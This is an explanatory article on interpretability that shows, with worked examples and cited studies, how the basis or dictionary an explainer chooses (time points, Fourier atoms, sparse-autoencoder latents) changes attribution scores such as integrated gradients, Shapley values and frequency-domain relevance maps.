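# When the features a model uses are not localized in the basis an explainer presents

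## Features, bases and what it means to be localized

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Explaining a trained network means identifying which parts or properties of the input it responds to. This requires a set of coordinates, such as the pixels of an image, the time points of a recording, the neurons of a hidden layer, or the units of a dictionary learned from the network's activity. Often, people use the coordinates the data arrived in by default. This does no harm when each feature the network responds to involves only one or a few coordinates. When a feature is spread thinly over all of them, a correct calculation can still be uninformative or misleading.

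The problem comes up in both attribution, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input, and mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for the variables a network computes with internally. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from signal processing.

### Vectors, bases and dictionaries

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A recording of 64 samples is a vector with 64 entries, or equally a point in a 64-dimensional space. The outputs of a layer of 64 neurons for one input also form a vector, called the layer's activation vector. The energy of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, and its norm is the square root of its energy. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero.

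A basis is a set of vectors such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. In an orthonormal basis, the basis vectors are orthogonal to one another and have norm one. Each coordinate of a vector is then its inner product with the corresponding basis vector, and the squared coordinates add up to the vector's energy. Switching to another orthonormal basis can therefore change how the energy is distributed among the coordinates, but not the total. For a recording, the obvious basis has one vector per time point, with a 1 at that point and zeros elsewhere.

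A vector has exactly one list of weights in a basis, but it generally has many in a dictionary, because a dictionary usually has more members, called atoms, than the space has dimensions. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 in the plane, the vector (1, 1) is the first atom plus the second, and it is also √2 times the third. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is sparser, meaning that it has fewer nonzero weights. The explanation basis is whichever basis or dictionary an explainer reports its result in.

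### One cosine in two bases

Take one cycle of a cosine over N = 64 samples, scaled to unit energy:

xₙ = √(2/64) · cos(2πn/64), for n = 0, 1, …, 63.

The largest entries, at n = 0 and n = 32, each hold 1/32 of the energy, or about 3%. It takes 39 of the 64 time points to reach 90% of the total.

A real Fourier basis for 64 samples consists of a constant vector, cosines and sines with 1 to 31 cycles, and a vector that alternates in sign, all with norm one. The signal above is one of these 64 vectors, so in this basis one of its coordinates is 1 and the other 63 are 0. (If the signal were shifted by an eighth of a cycle, its energy would divide equally between the one-cycle cosine and the one-cycle sine.) The signal is localized in the Fourier basis but not in time, so "localized" only has meaning relative to a stated basis.

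The simplest measure of spread is the number of nonzero entries. In the time basis, the cosine has 62, because it passes through zero at n = 16 and n = 48. Shifting it by half a sample raises the count to 64, though nothing important has changed. Hurley and Rickard (2008) object to the count for this reason in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, since it treats an infinitesimal value like a large one and a little noise makes it useless.

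Bandeira, Lewis and Mixon's *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing* instead uses numerical sparsity, the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm, or (Σ|xₙ|)² / Σxₙ². It equals k for a vector with k equal nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere, and it never exceeds the nonzero count. It also changes smoothly, so the half-sample slide only moves the cosine's value from 51.8 to 51.9.

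The participation ratio, (Σxₙ²)² / Σxₙ⁴, comes from physics, where its inverse is a standard measure of localization. *Memory preservation and cooperative shielding in complex quantum networks* (2025) interprets the ratio as the number of elements of the chosen basis that contribute significantly. For the cosine, the ratio is two thirds of 64, or about 42.7.

| Vector of 64 coordinates | Nonzero entries | Numerical sparsity | Participation ratio |
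|---|---|---|---|
| The cosine, in time points | 62 | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| The cosine, in the Fourier basis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One entry with 99% of the energy, the rest shared equally | 64 | 3.2 | 1.02 |

The bottom row shows why the choice of measure can matter. Its vector is as spread out as possible by the count, but practically a single coordinate by the participation ratio. The participation ratio uses fourth powers, so large entries dominate it, while the many small entries still affect numerical sparsity.

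None of this establishes a single right measure. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of wealth inequality, met them all. One criterion requires a measure to stay the same when a copy of a vector is appended to it. All three measures in the table double instead, which seems better for measuring how many coordinates carry something.

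### Attribution

An attribution divides a model's output among the coordinates of its input or of an internal layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) puts several methods into one notation. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the coordinate's change from the baseline. Masking, or occlusion, sets a coordinate to zero, runs the model again and records how far the output falls.

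Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. This ensures little about the quality of an explanation, as the cosine shows. Suppose the model is a linear detector, f(x) = Σwₙxₙ, whose weights wₙ are that same cosine. It outputs 1 when the input is the cosine. With a zero baseline, all three methods agree and credit time point n with xₙ². The credits sum to 1, as completeness requires, and no time point gets more than 1/32. The map has two broad humps, and a reader would struggle to guess from them that the model detects a one-cycle rhythm.

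Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to five choices that users rarely see. These are what it means for a coordinate to be absent, the reference input, the path of integration, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule that conserves a quantity as it passes back through the network. They take the input coordinates as given, with one entry in the attribution vector for each. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, treat the coordinates as a choice. Their method uses a transform T to map the input x to z = T(x) and assigns credit to the entries of z.

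### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

"Feature" has several meanings. Sarpong and Commey, like most writers on attribution, use it for an input coordinate. In work on network internals, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may refer to a linear direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. The present problem calls for a functional definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, in whatever form, and that its later computation depends on.

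Most methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes the feature vector, which is the direction, from the feature activation, which is the weight for a given input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

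If features are directions, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided the directions are not all orthogonal. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data in which few features were present at a time. A simple example has three features in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the inner products of the activation vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the two false values. If two features are present at strength 1, the inner product for each is ½ instead of 1. If all three are, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together.

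A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo such packing. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes a value for each latent i from an activation vector x, and a decoder rebuilds x from those values:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent i, cᵢ is its bias, b is an offset common to all latents, and the unit vectors dᵢ are the atoms. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. The atoms need a fixed length because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

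Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They call the learned units features, but "latent" is the safer word, since a latent may not correspond to something the model uses. The training objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, regardless of what later layers do with the activations.

### Words that are easy to confuse with "localized"

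The terms "sparse" and "localized" overlap heavily, but the vector with 99% of its energy in one entry is localized and not sparse, because it has 64 nonzero entries. Conversely, an activation vector may be sparse in a dictionary because it is a sum of just two atoms, even though both atoms spread over every neuron. Neuroscientists also require contiguity. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) call a neuron localized if it responds to a contiguous region much smaller than the whole input. Shuffling the coordinates destroys contiguity but doesn't change any measure in the table.

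A linearly represented feature need not be localized. Its direction might have 64 equal entries of 1/8, one for each neuron, and a single inner product would still recover it perfectly. A feature can also be localized without being linearly represented. For example, a neuron might output 1 when some property is present and either 0 or 2 when it is absent. That one coordinate carries the feature, but the feature's strength does not steadily increase or decrease along any direction.

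"Distributed" is the loosest of these terms. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, starts from the opposite idea, the local representation hypothesis, which holds that individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term contains two different ideas, composition and superposition. For example, a layer with one neuron for red and another for triangles represents a red triangle by activating both. This representation is distributed in the compositional sense, even though each feature has its own neuron.

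Localizing a feature to a single coordinate also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand it. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That neuron's activation is fully localized in the neuron basis. A smile in a photograph is spread over hundreds of pixels, yet people recognize it easily.

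### What exactly is spread out

The input signal, the model's sensitivity to the input, and a feature's direction among the neurons can each be localized, and people discussing the problem easily confuse the three.

Keep the cosine as the input, so that the signal spreads over time. A model that outputs only the sample at n = 0 has its whole sensitivity, the list of derivatives of its output with respect to each time point, on one coordinate. Time points explain this model perfectly well. The linear detector has a sensitivity as spread out as the signal. Yet if that detector is one neuron in a layer of 64, the feature it computes lies on a single neuron. Now rotate the layer's outputs and let the next layer's weights undo the rotation. With no nonlinearity in between, the network computes exactly what it did before, and the feature may lie across all 64 neurons. (Some layers do single out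 their own axes, which then form a privileged basis.)

Trained networks can have both localized and oscillating weights. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), half the hidden neurons of a fully connected network developed weights that were appreciably different from zero only in a small region of the input. The inverse participation ratio of these neurons grew large during training, while that of neurons with oscillating weights stayed very small. A small ratio in the input basis does not rule out structure, because a Fourier basis might represent oscillating weights with only a few coordinates.

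Evidence for this comes from networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) applies a Fourier transform to the first layer's weights. The initial random weights stay spread out after the transform, while periodic weights concentrate at a few frequencies. The inverse participation ratio, which measures this concentration, begins to rise sharply around the time of grokking, the late jump from memorizing the training examples to generalizing beyond them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the same ratio to follow learned parameters through training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) goes further and takes the sparsity of a network's input embedding in the Fourier basis as evidence that the network operates in that basis. This evidence is indirect, because the claim is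 about what the network does and sparsity is a property of its weights in a particular description.

When a model's features are not localized in the explanation basis, judging whether a different basis or dictionary is better involves three separate questions. The first is whether the description is concentrated, with a few coefficients carrying nearly everything. The second is whether it is unique, so that an analyst who starts again from the same data finds the same atoms. The third is whether the model computes with it, so that later layers depend on those quantities and not merely on something correlated with them. A description can be concentrated without being unique, and it can be both while the model computes with something else. Even after finding thousands of latents, Bricken and colleagues remained agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or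 whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

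## What a change of basis does to an attribution

Take a linear model f(x) = w·x and an orthonormal basis b₁, b₂, …, b_N. The input's coordinates in this basis are zᵢ = bᵢ·x, so the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ (bᵢ·w).

The derivative of the output with respect to zᵢ is bᵢ·w. Gradient times input therefore gives atom i the score

sᵢ = (bᵢ·x)(bᵢ·w).

These scores add up to w·x in every orthonormal basis, but each basis divides that total differently.

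For the detector in the previous section, x and w are both the one-cycle cosine. In the time basis, no point gets more than 1/32 of the total attribution, while in the Fourier basis the one-cycle cosine gets all of it and the other 63 atoms get 0.

If the detector's weights are instead a two-cycle cosine and the input stays the same, the output is zero. Every Fourier score is also zero, because no atom is present in both the input and the weights. In the time basis, 58 of the 64 points have nonzero scores, and the positive scores add up to about 0.39 and are cancelled by the negative ones. Both calculations are correct, and setting one time point to zero does change the output by the size of its score. But only the Fourier division makes it obvious that the model does not respond to this rhythm.

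The time scores alone do not determine the Fourier scores, so rotating the list of time scores does not produce them. In a 64 × 64 table of all the products xₙwₘ, the time scores are the diagonal entries, while each Fourier score is a weighted sum over the whole table. A change of orthonormal basis preserves the sum of the diagonal but alters its entries.

In an orthonormal basis, an atom's score depends only on that atom, the input and the weights, but in other bases it also depends on the other atoms. Let the input be x = (1, 1) and the weights be w = (1, 0). In the basis (1, 0), (0, 1), the atom (1, 0) has a score of 1, which is the total. If we replace (0, 1) with (1, 1)/√2, then x is √2 times the new atom, so the score of (1, 0) falls to 0. With an overcomplete dictionary, x can be written as many different combinations of atoms, so the scores are undefined until a rule selects one combination.

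### Nonlinear models

For a nonlinear model, let T be any invertible map from the input to new coordinates z = T(x). Then

f(x) = (f ∘ T⁻¹)(T(x)).

The right-hand side converts the input to the new coordinates and back before running the model. The output stays the same and the model needs no retraining. Because z is the input to the function f ∘ T⁻¹, any attribution method can divide the output among the entries of z. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, used this identity to find which spatial frequencies a network relied on to estimate the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps. They also trained networks on 500 simulated datasets in which a single frequency determined the label. Depending on the attribution method, a wrong frequency received the top score in 0.4% to 4.2% of cases.

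*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) extends the idea to hidden layers by inserting T followed by T⁻¹ anywhere in the network. Its DFT-LRP method applies the idea to frequencies. The cross-domain integrated gradients of Kechris and colleagues and *CENDRe* (2026), a method for extracting concepts from time-series models, rely on the same identity.

Changing coordinates from x to z = T(x) doesn't change the model's output, but it changes what each attribution method computes. If T is linear, integrated gradients still averages gradients over the same inputs, because a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x stays straight in the new coordinates. The average gradient g is therefore the same vector. In an orthonormal basis, the score for direction bᵢ is (bᵢ·(x − x′))(bᵢ·g), the same as for a linear model with weight vector g. If T is nonlinear, for example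 because it takes logarithms, a straight line in z is a curve in x, so the method averages gradients over different inputs.

Shapley values change more. In game theory, they divide a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. In attribution, the players are coordinates, and an absent coordinate takes its baseline value. If the players are time points, a partial coalition is a recording with some samples from the input and the rest from the baseline. If they are Fourier atoms, it has some frequency components from the input and the rest from the baseline. These recordings generally differ, and only the full and empty coalitions are sure to match. The Shapley value is provably the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out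 that researchers still get different Shapley values because they define absence in different ways. The uniqueness theorem also assumes a given list of players, so it does not determine which basis to use.

A change of basis changes what masking removes. Masking the time point n = 0 leaves the rest of the cosine intact, while masking the one-cycle atom removes the entire signal.

A small example illustrates all three methods. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how integrated gradients depend on the baseline. Rotating their coordinates by 45 degrees gives u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In these coordinates, the function is (u² − v²)/2 and the input is u = √2, v = 0.

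| Coordinates | Baseline, as (x₁, x₂) | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | (0, 0) | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| u, v | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| u, v | (1, 0) | ¾, ¼ | ¾, ¼ |

Whether a model's inputs interact can depend on the coordinates. In the top row, x₁ and x₂ interact. Neither produces any output without the other, so masking either one removes the entire output of 1, and the masking scores add up to 2. In the other coordinates, the same function is the sum of a term in u and a term in v, so u and v do not interact.

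Axioms don't determine which coordinates to use, because they apply within a basis that someone has already chosen. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists an axiom that uses linear models as a sanity check because their correct attribution is known by design. The two-cycle detector shows that this attribution is known only once the basis is fixed.

### Why the most concentrated attribution may be wrong

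Since the Fourier division of the cosine is so much clearer than the time division, it is tempting to trust whichever basis puts the score on the fewest coordinates. A simple thought experiment defeats this rule. Take any nonzero input x, make b₁ = x/|x| the first atom, where |x| is the norm of x, and complete the basis with vectors orthogonal to x. Then b₁·x = |x|, every other coordinate of x is zero, and

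s₁ = |x| · (x·w)/|x| = w·x.

When an input lies along a single atom of the chosen basis, a linear model's attribution gives that atom the whole score, whatever the weights are. The same is true of nonlinear models under integrated gradients, Shapley values and masking if the baseline is zero, because every other coordinate already equals its baseline value. The attribution is perfectly concentrated, but it shows only that the model responded to its input.

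This is awkward for the cosine example, because the winning Fourier atom there is exactly x/|x|. The Fourier basis is still defensible because nobody built it from that input. Requiring one basis for all inputs helps, since a basis built around one recording will usually spread the next recording's score over several atoms. But that requirement is not enough, because a basis of 64 vectors can give each of 64 mutually orthogonal recordings its own atom, and an overcomplete dictionary can do so for even more recordings. The analyst therefore also has to choose the basis before seeing the inputs and scores that will be used to judge it.

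For a linear model, the atom w/|w| meets both demands, as long as the analyst derives it from the weights alone. It receives the whole score for every input, which is correct because no part of the input orthogonal to w affects the output. The atom helps a person only if they can recognize w.

We can also require that an intervention on the model confirm the attribution. The obvious intervention, deleting the top-scoring atom, is useless here because deleting x/|x| from x leaves the zero vector, so the output falls to f(0) and the one-atom attribution passes. A better test changes the coordinates that scored zero. They scored zero because their values are zero for this input, but the model may still be sensitive to them. In the linear case, moving the input one unit along bᵢ changes the output by bᵢ·w, which can be large.

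Even good interventions prove little if the analyst can choose the coordinates too freely. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which a researcher maps a network's hidden states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, replaces one variable with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrary nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The problem does not arise if the maps must be linear, so the analyst has to fix the permitted class of maps in advance. That restriction would not exclude the one-atom basis, which is only a rotation, unless it is combined with the other demands.

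Some empirical evidence also counts against the rule. Kechris and colleagues compared attributions in four domains for a network that recognizes spoken digits. Wavelets gave the most concentrated attributions, with a complexity of 1.3 against 4.2 to 6.3 for the other three. They also had the worst faithfulness score, 0.254 against 0.097 to 0.19, where lower is better. This isn't decisive, since removing a wavelet and removing a frequency are different operations. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found a related problem in satellite and aerial images. When farmland fills most of an image, a sparseness score based on the Gini index can favour a compact but misleading map.

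### Dependence on the baseline

Attributions also depend on the baseline. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added the same image m to every input x of a digit classifier and changed the first layer's biases to cancel it. The modified network had the same gradients and made the same predictions as the original. Gradient times input gave different maps because it now multiplied the gradient by x + m instead of x. The researchers could choose m to target a map shaped like a hand-drawn cat. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also changed. With a black image as the baseline, they stayed the same under a uniform shift in brightness, because the darkest pixel value moved with the data, but they changed when m was a checkered pattern.

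Kindermans and colleagues concluded that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts. The inserted-transform identity suggests a less serious problem. Adding m is a change of coordinates, T(x) = x + m, and the second network is f ∘ T⁻¹. If the baseline also shifts, from x′ to x′ + m, integrated gradients returns exactly the same scores. The maps differed because the zero baseline was a different image in each coordinate system.

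Sundararajan and Najmi state the general form of this as an axiom that rescaling or shifting one coordinate, together with its baseline, should leave all scores unchanged. For example, a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The axiom does not cover transformations that mix coordinates, such as rotations. In the table above, the scores change between x₁, x₂ and u, v even when the baseline is the same point. For a linear model, the baseline affects the total to be divided, w·(x − x′), while the basis affects only how the method divides it.

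The baseline affects tests of attributions too. A common test, Deletion, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-scoring method depends on the replacement, even for linear models. If the test sets pixels to zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods. If it adds uniform noise, the plain gradient is optimal. A replacement can also raise the output. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples, covering part of a field with a black patch raised a network's confidence in the farmland class from 0.90 to 0.99.

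### Is attribution arbitrary?

Because the same model and input get different scores in different bases, a sceptic could argue that an attribution tells us nothing about the model. On this view, nothing about the model or the input favours one basis over another, so the choice of basis is free and the scores reflect the person who made it.

The sceptic is right that the scores differ, but may be wrong that nothing favours one basis. The identity shows that the function f alone does not, but a network also has nonlinearities that act on particular axes, and its activations have statistical structure. A rule for choosing a basis can also be independent of the starting coordinates. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) constructs an "interaction basis" that stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations, apart from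 reversed signs and some ambiguity when eigenvalues are equal. Such a rule removes the analyst's freedom to choose, but the model may still compute with something other than the basis it selects.

The argument's last step is its weakest. Setting sample 0 to zero and setting the one-cycle component to zero are different tests. For the cosine detector, the first lowers the output by 1/32 and the second lowers it by 1. Both results are facts about the model, and anyone can check them by running it. Sarpong and Commey take the same view of baselines, counting dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as canonical. Their reporting checklist has an item for stating what counts as a feature, and the explanation basis belongs there.

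The freedom to choose how to represent features can be abused. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, to explain an income classifier's result for one person. Age was the most important input. When they sorted ages into 12 equal intervals without changing the classifier, age dropped to fifth place and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. They warn that a lender could use this to hide age discrimination.

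Sorting ages into intervals is not a change of basis, because it discards information. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proved that for KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, sorting ages this way is equivalent to explaining the original model on altered data. The proof works because the sorting affects only one column, so KernelSHAP can mix two people's records before or after the sorting and get the same result. With a rotation, the order would matter. In Patel's experiments on 120 people, the score for age changed by more than sampling noise in all six conditions, but the ranking of the inputs barely changed, which suggests that large drops in rank are not typical.

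An attribution question can be well posed and still be the wrong one to ask. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain will still produce clean-looking maps, and nothing in the maps reveals the mistake.

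## Time-point saliency for models that read frequencies

A saliency map displays attribution scores over the input so that people can see where the high scores fall. People may recognize the marked region of a photograph as an ear or a wheel, but a map over a recording can only mark moments, which helps little if the model responds to a rhythm that runs through the whole recording.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) described this as a systematic failure in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*. They simulated series whose class depended either on a shapelet, which is a short stretch with a characteristic shape, or on a latent property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. They then explained the trained classifiers with integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME.

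*What about the Latent Space?* (2023), a longer version by the same authors, added real recordings from machine bearings. It included ten simulated tasks. In four, a shapelet filled a fifth of the series. The other six used frequency, phase or amplitude, with two tasks for each. The researchers built these series from one or ten sine waves and varied only the distribution of the deciding property between classes. They inspected the saliency maps by eye and scored them for faithfulness to the model. The maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent property.

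Poor classifiers do not explain this result. *What about the Latent Space?* lists accuracies of 91% to 97% on the frequency tasks for all six networks. One convolutional network reached 96% on these tasks but only 62% on the shapelet tasks, where the maps were better. The phase tasks are a partial exception, because a plain LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time, got only 52% on them. Its maps there are weak evidence about saliency methods, since it had learned almost nothing to explain.

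As a last resort, the researchers recommend extracting the latent property beforehand and using it as the network's input instead of the raw series. The saliency map is then easy to read, but it explains a new network. Explaining an existing network requires inserting a transform and its inverse in front of it, as the previous section described.

### A classifier with a known mechanism

Even with simulated data, a trained network may not use the intended features to tell the classes apart. Kechris and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by building a classifier by hand. Its inputs are cosines, cos(2πξt + φ), with the frequency ξ near 1 Hz in one class and near 4 Hz in the other. The network has two channels, one with a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above 2.5 Hz and one with a high-pass filter that removes those below. Each channel then applies a ReLU and averages the result over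 time.

Suppose a 1 Hz cosine of amplitude a enters the low-pass channel. The filter returns a 1 Hz wave of amplitude ab, where b is the filter's gain at 1 Hz. The ReLU sets the negative half of the wave to zero, and the average of the result is ab/π. The high-pass channel outputs almost nothing. The two outputs therefore measure how strong the signal is on each side of 2.5 Hz.

Integrated gradients over time points give this network a map with periodic peaks. The peaks are easy to calculate if the filters are ideal, with a gain of 1 for the frequencies they pass and 0 for the rest, and if the recording holds a whole number of cycles. Let θₙ be the phase of the wave at time point n. With a zero baseline, the low-pass channel gives that point the score

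(a/N) · (½ cos θₙ + (2/π) cos² θₙ).

The scores add up to a/π, as completeness requires. They have a tall peak at each crest, a peak about 12% as tall at each trough, and slightly negative values in between.

If we replace the low-pass filter with one that lets every frequency through unchanged, the channel no longer distinguishes 1 Hz from 4 Hz. Its score for time point n is xₙ/N where xₙ is positive and zero elsewhere, so its time map again has one tall peak at each crest, with the same total. A reader who saw only the two time maps would have trouble telling which channel was selective.

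In the frequency domain, Kechris and colleagues' map gives all the credit to the 1 Hz component for an input from the first class and to the 4 Hz component for one from the second. This is far easier to read, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. As the previous section showed, a pure cosine lies along a single Fourier atom, which gets the whole score whatever the model is, so the unselective channel would have the same frequency map.

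In another experiment, each channel was fed cosines of many frequencies, and the scores traced the filter's response. This reveals the mechanism, but the score for a pure cosine is just the channel's output, so plotting the output against frequency would have revealed it too. Attribution is tested only when an input contains several frequencies and the method has to divide the credit among them.

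### Complex coefficients and three applications

The Fourier transform usually produces complex numbers. The coefficient zₖ = pₖ + iqₖ holds the cosine part of frequency k in pₖ and the sine part in qₖ (up to sign), and its absolute value is the amplitude. Ordinary integrated gradients are defined only for real inputs. Kechris and colleagues' extension, cross-domain integrated gradients, treats pₖ and qₖ as two real coordinates and adds their scores:

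IGₖ = ∫₀¹ [ (pₖ − p′ₖ) ∂g/∂pₖ + (qₖ − q′ₖ) ∂g/∂qₖ ] dt

Here g is the model with the inverse transform in front of it, the primes mark the baseline, and t runs along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores still satisfy completeness. Adding the cosine and sine scores makes sense because choosing a different time zero rotates the pair (pₖ, qₖ), which changes the separate scores but not their sum.

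Kechris and colleagues chose a different transform for each of three applications. For a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, they used the Fourier transform. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores were high at the heart's frequency and at twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the scores were high at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

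For a seizure detector that reads electrical signals from the scalp, the signals were separated into statistically independent sources using independent component analysis. The source with most of the epileptic activity got the highest saliency score, and those containing muscle interference got almost none. The third model, TimesFM, forecasts time series it was not trained on. When its forecast of a synthetic series was split into trend and season, most of the long-range error came from the trend. The model underestimated the trend by 21%, while its error for the season was 5.1%.

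In all three cases, the researchers already knew what a sensible model should rely on and chose the transform accordingly. The heart-rate example would be much harder to interpret if nobody knew the heart's frequency.

### From time scores to frequency scores

Another method, DFT-LRP, starts from a finished time map. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, by Vielhaben and colleagues, builds it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions to its value. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances Rₙ of the time points add up to the output.

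DFT-LRP adds one more layer below the input. This layer is the inverse discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which builds each sample from the amplitudes rₖ and phases φₖ of the frequencies:

xₙ = (1/√N) Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

Frequency k contributes one term to each sample, so it receives that term's share of the sample's relevance. Adding up its shares over all the samples gives

Rₖ = (rₖ/√N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) · Rₙ/xₙ.

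When we sum Rₖ over all frequencies, the cosine terms add up to xₙ, which cancels the xₙ in the denominator. The frequency scores therefore have the same total as the time scores.

Time scores alone do not determine Fourier scores, so DFT-LRP also uses the recording. Under most LRP rules, Rₙ is xₙ times some number cₙ. Dividing Rₙ by xₙ recovers cₙ, which plays the same role as a weight in a linear model. The division is unstable where xₙ is close to zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

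They tested the method on sums of sine waves, each 2,560 samples long. The network had to identify which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 (in cycles per recording) were present, with one class for each of the 16 combinations. They trained one network on nearly clean signals and another on noisy ones, and both were more than 99% accurate. In the time domain, relevance was spread almost evenly over the recording. In the frequency domain, the informative frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance in the clean task and 80% in the noisy one. With the plain gradient, they received only 51% and 46%. The drop from 94% to 80% disappeared when the researchers ignored frequencies above 60, which contained only noise.

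This benchmark doesn't capture how much a network depends on a frequency being absent. To recognize the class "5 only", a network must also detect that 16, 32 and 53 are missing, but a missing frequency has an amplitude of zero and therefore a score of zero.

Vielhaben and colleagues examined networks that classify speakers as male or female from spoken digits. The fundamental frequency of the voice is about 85 to 155 Hz in men and 165 to 255 Hz in women. For a network that took the waveform as input, relevance for male speakers was highest at 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz, which suggests that it used the fundamental and two of its multiples. A second network took the frequency spectrum as input and relied mostly on the fundamental. The correlation between the two networks' frequency scores was 0.43.

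Comparing networks trained on different input representations requires a shared basis. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, used DFT-LRP to compare two classifiers of city sounds, one trained on waveforms and the other on spectrograms. The classifiers recognized drilling about equally well, but the most relevant frequency for drilling was 1,414 Hz in the waveform network and 528 Hz in the spectrogram network.

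The frequency scores can also expose shortcuts. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-frequency noise to every spoken zero in a training set, and the trained network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. Its frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. They also found that the mean of the signal was often the most relevant component for a heartbeat classifier, and concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut. That conclusion depends on the zero baseline, because a baseline with the same mean as the recording would give the mean a relevance of zero.

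### Masking frequencies

*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) needs only the network's outputs, while LRP and integrated gradients need access to its internals. It transforms the recording into frequencies, sets a random half of them to zero, transforms the result back and runs the model on it. After thousands of repetitions, a frequency's score is in effect the average output over the runs that kept it.

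A repeat of the four-frequency task measured what percentage of the top-ranked frequencies were correct. For a network trained on nearly clean signals, FreqRISE scored 100%, and integrated gradients and LRP each scored 99.1%. For a network trained on noisy signals, FreqRISE still scored 100%, but LRP fell to 63.8% and integrated gradients to 52.4%. An attribution can therefore be poor even in a suitable basis.

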